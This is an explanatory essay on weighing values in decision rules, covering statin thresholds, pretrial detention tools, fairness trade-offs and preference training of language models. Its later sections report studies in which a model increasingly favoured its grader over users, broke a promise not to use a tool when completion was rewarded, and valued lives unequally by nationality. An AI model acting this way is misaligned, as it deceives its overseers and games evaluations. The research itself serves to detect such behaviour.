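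For a high-intensity statin, Guideline Central gives a 45% reduction in events and one case of diabetes for every 33 people treated, which puts the break-even risk at about 7%. But this compares the statin with no treatment, and a patient who could take a weaker statin should compare the two. The stronger one prevents another 10% of events and causes about two more cases of diabetes per 100 people. If a case of diabetes is as bad as an event, the stronger statin is better only above a risk of about 20%.

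The panel recommends high-intensity treatment from a risk of 10%. On these figures, that makes sense only if a case of diabetes is at most about half as bad as an event. If it is half as bad, the threshold for starting a moderate-intensity statin would be 1.4%, unless taking tablets has some other downside. Both of the panel's thresholds fit if diabetes is half as bad as an event and taking tablets for ten years is about 0.6% as bad as an event, but the panel does not state any such values.

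The average also combines patients with different risks of developing diabetes. Almost everyone who develops diabetes on a statin already had blood sugar close to the diabetic range. By the panel's reasoning, people with normal blood sugar should therefore have a much lower threshold than people with prediabetes.

Some of the disagreement is factual. The medical publisher EBSCO estimates that statins lower a 3% risk by 0.66 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat about 150 people to prevent one event. That is a relative reduction of 22% instead of 35%, and with the same diabetes figure it raises the break-even risk to 4.5%. In a separate summary, EBSCO notes that the lower thresholds rest mainly on a large meta-analysis and that no new trials support them. But the meta-analysis found that statins prevented events in people whose ten-year risk without treatment was about 3%, so the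 lack of new trials is a weak objection to a 3% threshold.

### Thirty years instead of ten

The old rules had no thirty-year criterion. This criterion accounts for most of the optional expansion, because many people in their forties and fifties have a low risk over ten years but a much higher risk over thirty. Ahmed Sayed and colleagues found that 16 million adults aged 30 to 59 had a ten-year risk below 3% and a thirty-year risk of at least 10%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*. Only 8 million people in that age group reached the ten-year threshold.

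Blumenthal and colleagues argue that a ten-year forecast is poorly suited to young adults because cholesterol damages arteries over decades and treatment could reduce the total exposure. They concede that nobody has run trials of starting statins in people with a ten-year risk below 3%, because they would take too long. The guideline grades the evidence for this recommendation as limited.

Per year of treatment, the new criterion is about as demanding as the 3% threshold. If a statin prevents 35% of events throughout treatment, preventing one event takes about 860 person-years of treatment among people with a 10% thirty-year risk, and about 950 among people with a 3% ten-year risk.

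But a 40-year-old can also start a statin later. Suppose this person's risk is 2% over ten years and 12% over thirty. A statin would lower the ten-year risk by only 0.7 percentage points, and starting at 50 could still provide much of the later benefit. The case for starting now therefore depends on how much damage early treatment would prevent that later treatment could not undo. This is a factual question, which the panel had to answer from observational studies because there were no long trials. Patients must then decide whether a smaller risk in their sixties is worth taking tablets in their forties.

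The forecast is also uncertain. Diao and colleagues could not check PREVENT's thirty-year estimates because the national survey does not follow people long enough.

### The risk without a statin

The threshold formula requires the risk without treatment. Records of treated patients can understate that risk, as they did for pneumonia patients with asthma. PREVENT accounts for statin use at the outset, but not for statins started later.

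*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 193,885 members of a Californian health plan. None had diabetes or cardiovascular disease, and none had received a statin in the previous two years. Over the next ten years, 49% filled at least one statin prescription.

| PREVENT estimate | Average predicted risk | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, some statin use |
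| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |

PREVENT looked accurate, if slightly high, for the whole population, but it underestimated the risk of people who never took a statin. (The 8.2% may be a misprint, since it lies outside its confidence interval of 8.6% to 9.9%, and the event counts give about 9.2%.) The old calculator came closer for people without statins, predicting an average of 8.6% against an observed rate of 8.3%.

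This matters for a decision to start treatment because the panel took its 3% threshold from event rates in trials. If PREVENT's estimates already include some of the benefit of statins, a patient with an estimate of 2.8% might have an untreated risk above 3% and go untreated. It also weakens the claim that the old calculator overstated risk by 40% to 80%. Part of that gap may exist because people it identified as high-risk then took statins.

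But the comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Lee and colleagues classed people as statin users if they filled a prescription at any time before an event. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill one, so early events are more likely to be counted in the group without statins, which makes that group's rate too high. The overall rate gives a rough check. About three-quarters of people with estimates between 5% and 7.5% used a statin at some point. Even if all of them had taken it for the full ten years and it had prevented 35% of their events, the observed 5.2% would imply an untreated risk of about 7%. The true figure is probably lower, since only 11% of statin users in the study had tablets for more than 80% of the follow-up period. PREVENT's 6.1% may therefore be fairly close to the untreated risk.

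### Who should choose the threshold?

A panel can estimate how many events a statin prevents, but it has no special knowledge of how much a particular patient minds taking one. Physician's Weekly describes a survey of 304 people who had been told about the benefits and risks. At a ten-year risk below 5%, 31.1% wanted a statin, compared with 82.6% at a risk above 50%. Any single threshold would therefore go against the wishes of many people on both sides of it. The EE+ POEM Archive's *Many patients informed of the absolute risk reduction with statin therapy* (2026) also reports that many would decline treatment once they knew how much it lowered their risk.

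EBSCO's reviewers object that the guideline endorses shared decisions but mostly discusses reasons to treat. They want patients to be told how large the benefit is and to weigh it against cost, side effects and the inconvenience of taking tablets, especially if they are young enough to take them for decades. In Sensible Medicine's *Guidelines, Evidence-based Medicine, and the Practice of Medicine*, a doctor describes one patient who ignores a strong case for a statin, and others who take drugs for the chance of a 1% reduction in a risk that is already below 3%.

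The panel can answer that it left room for preferences. Blumenthal and colleagues say that the benefit is marginal near 3%, and they recommend discussing harms, costs and the patient's values before treatment. Michelle O'Donoghue, in an editorial quoted by the American College of Cardiology, sees the main change as widening the group with whom doctors should discuss long-term prevention. A low threshold is easier to defend if it prompts a discussion, because a conversation burdens a patient much less than years of treatment. This defense fits the optional criteria better than the firm recommendation to start a statin at 5%.

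Anderson sat on the panel but also co-wrote *Statins for Primary Prevention* (Richman, Hung and Anderson, 2026), whose subtitle refers to a gap between guidelines and patient preferences, so the dispute does not divide neatly into panel members and critics. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, he said some of his younger patients can probably put off treatment if they focus on diet, exercise and weight, while early treatment may suit those who want to reduce their risk as far as possible.

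Doctors could ask patients for the missing value directly, for example as the smallest reduction in ten-year risk that would make a daily tablet worthwhile. Dividing that reduction by the statin's relative risk reduction gives the patient's personal threshold. If a statin prevents 35% of events, someone who wants a reduction of at least two percentage points should start at a risk of 5.7%, and someone satisfied with half a percentage point should start at 1.4%. As with other elicitation questions, the answers may depend on the wording, and patients still need a reliable estimate of the benefit.

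Hospitals may make much of the decision when they set up their software. Diao and colleagues note that health systems have not agreed whether to apply the firm recommendation or the optional criteria. The number of adults who qualify for statins differs by 32.5 million between the two.

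## Testing decisions against different values: pretrial release

A disagreement about values matters in practice only where it changes a decision. A reviewer can find where this happens by keeping a system's predictions fixed, running its decision rule with each set of values that people seriously hold, and listing the cases in which the decision changes.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can await trial at home, must first deposit money as cash bail, or must stay in jail. Suppose, using invented figures, that a court has estimated the chance that each of 1,000 defendants will commit a violent crime if released. Assume also that jail would prevent all these crimes. A public defender thinks one such crime is as bad as four detentions, while a prosecutor thinks it is as bad as twenty.

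| Defendants | Risk if released | Crime-to-detention ratio at which the decision changes | Public defender (4) | Prosecutor (20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 2% | 50 | release | release |
| 250 | 8% | 12.5 | release | detain |
| 100 | 20% | 5 | release | detain |
| 50 | 40% | 2.5 | detain | detain |

The two agree about 650 defendants and disagree about the other 350. The middle column is one divided by the risk, so the reviewer doesn't have to try values one at a time. Someone who sets the ratio at ten, for example, can see that they would detain the last two groups.

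The result depends on whose values the reviewer includes. Some people believe that the state may never jail anyone for a crime they have not yet committed. Adding that view leaves 600 decisions that everyone agrees on, all of them releases. People can also agree because a prediction is wrong. If the true risk in the first group were 6%, the prosecutor would want to detain all 600. Repeating the test with the values fixed and the predictions varied shows which decisions need better evidence.

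### A national score and a local table

Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which was developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses a defendant's age and eight items of criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own table, called a Decision Making Framework, to turn the scores into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring.

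Two counties can therefore give a defendant the same scores and recommend different release conditions, much as two hospitals can apply different thresholds to the same risk. A county can test its table by applying a neighbouring county's table to last year's scores and counting the recommendations that change.

The division is incomplete because the violence flag uses the same national cutoff in every county, regardless of the county's values. A score of 4 is also not a probability, so the people writing a table need to know how often local defendants with that score are arrested again before they can weigh the risk against the harm of jail.

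### How bad is a day in jail?

In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. The law does not specify how to compare the two. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) interpret the law to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it inflicts. They argue that the harm to the detainee must count in full because the state may not punish people before trial.

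To compare the harms, the researchers asked people to imagine suffering each one themselves. Stevenson describes the method in UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim. They then chose between, say, a month in jail and a burglary, and those who preferred jail faced a longer term in the next question. Finally, they named the time in jail that would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers asked respondents about themselves because they expected people to assume that a stranger in jail had probably done something wrong, and so to care less about him.

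The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The table shows how many crimes each detention would have to prevent to offset its harm. A number below one can be read as a probability.

| Length of detention | Burglaries | Robberies | Serious assaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1 | 1/3 | 1/30 |
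| 3 days | 3 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 30 days | 30 | 10 | 1 |

Some of these entries are based on the assumption that thirty days in jail are thirty times as bad as one. The harm may not be proportional to the length of detention, since the first night could be the most frightening, and a person might keep a job after missing one day but lose it after missing a month.

*Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, published in The Appeal, suggests that a two-week detention might be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time. Risk tools do not identify such people. In a 2010 validation of COMPAS, a widely used tool, only 2.5% of the highest-risk group had a new arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 people from this group for a month to prevent one such offence. By the median respondent's values, this would do 40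 times as much harm as it prevented.

That conclusion holds even under large changes in the values. To reverse it, someone would have to consider a serious assault as bad as 40 months in jail. The prediction is easier to challenge, because many offences never lead to an arrest. If only one in four did, the true risk would be 10% and the break-even point would fall to ten months, which is still ten times the median answer.

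The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents may not accurately imagine what jail or crime is like, although nearly a third said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and this group's median answers were almost the same as everyone else's. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which Stevenson and Mayson wrote with two researchers who had independently devised the same method, acknowledges that the method leaves out harm to families and communities. Those two researchers found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant gender difference.

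One way to defend current detention rates is to give a defendant's suffering less weight than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts do this implicitly. They concede that weighing the two equally can seem unjust when a defendant has credibly threatened someone, but they find a lower weight for the defendant very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

### Counting what would have happened otherwise

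A risk score gives the chance of a new arrest after release, but a judge also needs to know the chance after cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that uses both. It also allows counterfactual utility, in which the value of a decision can depend on what would have happened under the other decision. Suppose a judge imposes cash bail on two people and neither commits a crime. One would have committed a crime if released without bail, and the other would not. An ordinary utility function depends only on the decision and its result, so it treats the two cases alike, although many people would say the judge wronged the second defendant.

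Imai and colleagues set the penalty for a crime after release at 1 and vary three other numbers. Cash bail itself has a penalty of *c*, and a crime after cash bail has a penalty of *k*, which ranges from 0 to 1. They add a penalty for regret, *r*, when a judge imposes bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. If a judge releases someone who would have stayed out of trouble on bail, the regret penalty is smaller, at *r* × *k*. Together, these give the following penalties.

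| When the defendant would be arrested again | Penalty for release | Penalty for cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | *rk* | *c* + *r* |
| Only after cash bail | 0 | *c* + *k* + *r* |
| Only after release | 1 + *rk* | *c* |
| After either decision | 1 | *c* + *k* |

Let *p*₀ be the chance of a new arrest after release and *p*₁ the chance after cash bail. Comparing the expected penalties shows that cash bail is worthwhile when

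*p*₀ − *k* × *p*₁ ≥ (*c* + *r*(1 − *k*)) / (1 + *r*).

Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of a new arrest after release and a 20% chance after cash bail, and *c* is 0.15. With the predictions fixed, each change in *k* or *r* reverses the decision.

| | Crimes after bail count for nothing (*k* = 0) | Crimes count equally after either decision (*k* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regret (*r* = 0) | 30% is above 15%: cash bail | 10% is below 15%: release |
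| Full regret (*r* = 1) | 30% is below 57.5%: release | 10% is above 7.5%: cash bail |

In the first column, regret favours release because a judge can regret only unnecessary bail. In the second column, a judge can also regret releasing someone who then commits a crime that bail would have prevented. Regret then doubles the importance of the difference in risk, while the burden of bail stays the same.

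The top left cell describes a court that acts on the risk score alone and ignores crimes committed after bail. Imai and colleagues justify values of *k* below 1 by saying that a crime can look worse when it follows a release. It may look worse to the judge, who could face bad publicity, but the victim suffers the same harm either way. A court therefore has to decide whose utility it is measuring before it chooses *k*.

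The penalties must add up in this way because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Suppose 30% of defendants would be arrested again after release and 30% after cash bail. These could be the same people, if bail has no effect, or different people, if bail prevents some arrests and causes others. Researchers cannot tell which from court records. With additive penalties, the average penalty is the same in both cases, so they can estimate it anyway.

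### Judges with and without the tool

Imai and colleagues applied the framework to a randomised trial in four Utah counties. They kept only each person's first arrest, which left 9,855 cases. For a random half of the defendants, judges saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' written accounts of the arrests, which makes it more plausible that they could adjust for the judges' reasons. The table simplifies the decisions to two options, release or cash bail.

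| PSA's recommendation and judge's decision | Share of cases, PSA hidden | Share of cases, PSA shown | New arrest, PSA hidden | New arrest, PSA shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release; judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release; judge set bail | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Not release; judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Not release; judge set bail | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

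Judges set cash bail in about 82% of cases without the PSA and about 76% with it, so the PSA looks better the more harmful cash bail is. Suppose that cash bail is a tenth as bad as a crime, that crimes count equally after either decision, and that there is no regret. Setting bail for five fewer people in every hundred is then worthwhile if it leads to less than about half an extra crime per hundred people.

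The researchers tested many combinations of values to see whether judges did clearly better with the PSA, clearly better without it, or neither. Assigning a larger loss to cash bail widened the range of other values for which the PSA clearly helped. Assigning a larger loss to a crime after bail generally did too, but for violent arrests with no regret it narrowed the range. A little regret tended to widen the range further, but the effect weakened as regret grew.

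The researchers also fitted a simple decision tree with at most two successive questions about each defendant. As they raised the values assigned to regret and the harm of cash bail, the judges' expected utility fell much more sharply than the tree's, whether or not the judges saw the PSA. This comparison favors the tree, because the researchers refitted it for each set of values while the judges' decisions stayed the same. A judge who knew that the court now considered bail twice as harmful might also have released more people.

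Also, when judges have only two options, ordinary costs can express everything that regret does. In the earlier example, a judge with full regret and *k* = 0 makes the same choices as one with no regret who puts the cost of cash bail at 0.575 instead of 0.15. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the equivalence can fail when judges have more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention without bail, but their main results use only two.

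The study does not establish which values are right, and it calls for careful elicitation of values before anyone uses such a score. Stevenson and Mayson's survey suggests a starting point, which is to count a month in jail as equal to one serious assault. Suppose cash bail leaves one defendant in four in jail for a month. The average harm per defendant is then equal to 0.25 serious assaults, so for the decision to carry no regret, bail would have to lower the risk of a serious assault by at least 25 percentage points. No group in the Utah table had a rate of new arrests that high over two years, even counting minor offences, although nobody knows what the people given bail would have done if released.

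### Reading an override

When the PSA recommended release, judges set cash bail in 72% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 80% if they did not, so most of these disagreements were not reactions to the tool. An override may mean that the judge has information the model lacks, has made a mistake, or weighs the harms differently.

The Utah figures give some support to the first explanation. Among defendants the PSA would have released, those given cash bail were arrested again more often than those the judges released (14.8% versus 11.8% when judges saw the PSA). Judges may have noticed signs of risk in the files. But cash bail could also have affected these rates, either by keeping people in jail, where the study could not record a new arrest, or by causing them to lose their jobs.

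Even a judge with better information needs values that justify the override. If releasing the people in the 14.8% group would have raised their rate of new arrests to 20%, bail prevented about five new arrests per hundred people. That is worthwhile only if one new arrest is at least 19 times as bad as setting cash bail for one person.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues published the best-known early study of the second explanation, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018). They trained an algorithm on New York City arrests and estimated that ranking defendants by its predictions could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 40% without more crime. They also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, which keeps a judge's regular habits but drops the variation from case to case. Dropping that variation made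 decisions better, when it should have made them worse if the variation reflected private information. This suggests that judges were responding to irrelevant details, a different mistake from that of the radiologists who misused accurate probabilities.

Kleinberg and colleagues saw that the third explanation could undermine their comparison. An algorithm scored only on missed court dates may appear to beat a judge who is also trying to prevent violence or avoid racial disparities. They called this error omitted payoff bias. To check for it, they tested other outcomes judges might care about and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The check covers only the outcomes they thought to measure, so a judge who released a parent to stay home with a young child would still look mistaken.

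A judge's overrides, like choices in general, cannot by themselves identify the judge's values. Incentives make those values even harder to infer. As Stevenson explains on the UVA Law podcast, a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face bad press or even lose the job, while nobody learns which detainees would have been harmless. Courts could ask judges to record whether each override rests on a new fact, doubt about the score or a different weighing of harms. Analysts could check the first two against later results, while the third belongs in a discussion of the local table.

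### Fairness as part of the utility function

Developers often treat fairness as a constraint, for example by requiring equal detention rates across racial groups. Choosing such a rule also involves a judgment about utility, namely that reducing a certain inequality is worth a certain loss elsewhere. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) therefore analyses bias with a social welfare function, which ranks results for society as a whole. A reviewer can vary the weight on inequality like any other value, but cannot do this one case at a time, because whether a decision narrows the gap between groups depends on how the system treats everyone else.

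In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) worked out which decision rules give the best available trade-offs between the decision maker's utility and a single measure of fairness based on each group's average benefit. They proved that all such rules use a threshold for each group. Some of these thresholds are upper limits, so they select the people with the lowest probability of success.

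In one of their simulated examples, people gain 1 from a correct positive decision and lose 1 from a mistaken one, as with a treatment that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy. A decision rule counts as fair if the gap between two groups' average benefit is small. To get the gap below 0.18, the best rule for the better-off group treats only people whose chance of needing treatment is below a cutoff, which narrows the gap by making that group worse off.

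The measure counts any reduction in the gap between the groups as an improvement, even one that harms the better-off group and helps nobody. Few people who ask for fairness want this. Measuring fairness by the average benefit of the worse-off group, which Wilms and Heitz's framework also allows, would stop counting harm to the other group as an improvement.

Forbidding a system to use group membership may not prevent it from applying different thresholds to different groups. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that another team had designed to balance accuracy and equality without access to group membership. The algorithm still applied different thresholds to the two groups, because other information about people can partly reveal which group they belong to.

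## Language models trained on human preferences

The systems described so far choose among a few actions, so a court or a hospital can write down its values as a handful of numbers. A language model chooses among all the texts it could produce, and nobody can assign a utility to each one. Developers instead collect judgments about samples of the model's writing and train it on those judgments. A single network then combines a prediction of what people write with a ranking of the texts they prefer.

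Pretraining supplies the prediction, and preference training then adds the ranking. In pretraining, developers train a network on a huge amount of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. They use log loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability π₀(*y*) of a whole answer *y* to a given prompt. This measures how likely the answer is to follow the prompt in the kind of text the network was trained on, so a popular myth about colds may well be more likely than the truth.

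### Comparisons, rewards and distance

The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters first compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score *r*(*y*), to predict those picks. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

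1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If raters choose A 73% of the time, the scores differ by about 1, as the utilities did for the tea drinker with a β of 1. The reward model is therefore also a predictor, and it predicts the raters' judgment.

Finally, developers adjust the language model to maximise

E[*r*(*y*)] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the adjusted model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the adjusted model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the adjusted model favours answers that the original rarely gave. The penalty is useful because raters have compared only a small sample of texts, and the reward model's scores are less reliable for texts unlike those. The number β is the price of distance. (It works in the opposite direction to the β for tea drinkers, so here a small value means a strong pull towards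 the higher score.)

The solution is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. For example, if a model has three possible answers to a health question and raters like detail, the more detailed answers would tend to gain probability relative to the less detailed ones.

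| Answer | Reward | Original model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 0 | 50% | 21% | 6% |
| Medium | 1 | 40% | 47% | 33% |
| Detailed | 2 | 10% | 32% | 61% |

With β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.5 × 1, 0.4 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39. Always giving the detailed answer would score −0.3, a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10, or 2.3. The original model scores 0.6, and the mixture in the fourth column scores 0.84, which is the maximum.

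The formula has one factor for prediction and one for preference, but the finished model outputs only their product, so its 61% for the detailed answer is no longer a forecast of what people write. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a related side effect. Before this stage of training, the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was much worse.

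### Dropping the separate reward model

Anyone who has both the original and the finished model can undo the multiplication, because rearranging the formula gives

*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + a constant.

In the β = 1 column, the log ratio is 1.16 for the detailed answer and −0.84 for the brief one. These differ by 2, which is also the difference between the two answers' rewards.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, uses this relationship to train on the comparisons directly. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B, let

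*d* = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)).

The constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. Substituting *d* for the difference in rewards gives the model's implied probability that the rater would choose A, and the log loss on that comparison is log(1 + exp(−*d*)). Training starts with π equal to π₀, so *d* is 0, the implied probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of A's probability to B's rises above its value in the original model.

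Direct preference optimisation needs no reinforcement learning, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it did as well as or better than existing forms of RLHF with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for moving away from π₀ remains, because π₀ appears in the loss. Developers also avoid training a separate reward model, which can badly mislead later training if it is poor, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns. But they then have no such model to inspect or use to score new answers. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well their method generalises to unfamiliar prompts compared with using an explicit reward.

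### Whose ranking it is

A reward model predicts the choices of particular people. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made RLHF widely known, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly because their ratings agreed with the researchers' own. The researchers also wrote the instructions on what counted as a good answer. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

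Written principles can replace some human raters. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model used a list of principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful. The values come from the researchers who wrote the list and from what the judging model has learned about how to apply it.

Whoever combines the raters' judgments also chooses how strongly the model favors the majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a formal answer and 40% a casual one, and the original model gives each half the time. If the training setting β is 1, the trained model is formal 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model is formal 98% of the time. The comparisons also don't record how much each rater cared, so a minority with a strong objection counts no more than an equally large one with a faint preference.

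Developers may also score answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and add up the scores. They have to choose how much weight to give each quality, much as the transplant network did.

### When the training helps and when it costs

Gans treats RLHF as another case of preference embedding, but proves separate results for it because the separation theorem does not apply. That theorem compares sets of predictions with the same average, whereas RLHF is meant to raise the average quality of answers.

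In the first case, the reward is exactly the probability that an answer is acceptable, and the value of a system never falls as its answers become more acceptable. RLHF then cannot lower the expected value, whatever β is, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of more acceptable answers by larger factors.

The second concerns users who want different things. One user might value the brief answer at 2, the medium one at 1 and the detailed one at 0, the reverse of the raters' values. The original model gives this user 1.4 on average. Training with β = 1 reduces that to 0.9, and β = 0.5 reduces it to 0.44. A system that kept all three answers available and picked one after learning who was asking could give this user and the raters 2 each. Gans proves that if users' priorities vary and lead to different best answers, strong enough training on one set of priorities does worse on average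 than choosing the answer after learning who is asking.

That comparison favors the alternative because it assumes a search of every possible answer and ignores the computation this would take. In practice, a developer would have to draw 22 answers from the original model for a 90% chance of seeing the detailed one. Gans accepts that training preferences into the model is better when there is time to draw only a few answers. The theorem also assumes a fixed prompt. If a user adds "keep it short", the prompt changes, and a good reward model will rank the brief answer first. The loss mainly affects people who don't say what they want, or whose requests the developer has trained the model to resist.

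Gans's third result is about a reward that is partly wrong. In one example, 60% of the reward comes from how acceptable an answer is and 40% from an irrelevant feature, which might be a confident tone. The three answers are acceptable with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 40%, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer gets the highest reward, but the original model gives it only 2% of the time. Applying the formula gives these results:

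| | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 74% |
| β = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 82% |
| β = 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 78% |
| β = 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 55% |

Mild training helps even though the reward is wrong, but strong training gives worse results than no training. Checking the original model's answers could miss the problem, because reward and acceptability are positively correlated in those answers.

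Products built on language models often include a part where values can stay separate. A second model estimates the probability *q* that a draft is acceptable, and the software shows the draft or generates another. In Gans's version, showing an acceptable draft gains 1, showing an unacceptable one loses *c*, and generating another costs *d*. The software should show the draft when

*q* ≥ (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*).

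If *d* is 0.5, a general chatbot with a *c* of 9 needs a *q* of 85%, and an app for children with a *c* of 49 needs a *q* of 97%. Both can use the same estimate of *q*, provided "acceptable" means the same thing for both.

### What the finished model pursues

The formula describes which answers training favours, but not what a trained model will do in new situations. A model that tries to help users will behave the same as one that tries to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards help. The behaviour fits both aims, just as the doctor's choices fitted several. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

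The researchers used four saved stages of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment therefore tests what reinforcement learning can do to a model, and less directly tests RLHF in a finished product. The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, and trained two copies of each model on them. In one pair, the first copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. If the two copies then wrote different code, the direction of the difference showed whose preference they followed. The documents had to give the two authorities opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted inferred that the others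 wanted it too.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's choices favored the grader more at later stages of training, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as rewarding different things, one completed tasks and the other honesty.

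| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's 9% would be an excellent result on an honesty test, but it depended on what the model had learned about the grader. More honesty training might not fix this, because the model could learn when graders check for honesty and keep the same aims.

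Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, although a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The method also detected much stronger grader-following in a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. The evidence that grader-following rises during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the fake documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, since both would follow the grader.

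### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

If researchers can't tell what a model prefers from its training reward, they can try asking the model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and made them answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

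To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) that varies from one answer to the next with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The researchers adjusted the averages and variances to fit the answers and tested them on other comparisons.

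Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. In larger models, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

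Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and to rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The ratio depends partly on the curve used to fit the utility of saving *N* lives, *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*. On this curve, saving 1,000 people instead of 100 adds the same utility as saving 10 instead of one, so a modest gap in utility can become a tenfold gap in lives. The tenfold ratio is therefore less certain than the unequal ranking of nationalities, which is still troubling.

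Some models choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for, which suggests that their answers are unstable. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Treating such answers as ties also improved predictions of other choices. This is good evidence of indifference in this case, though a model with no view about two outcomes would give the same answers. For GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the rankings were also largely consistent across seven languages and different wordings.

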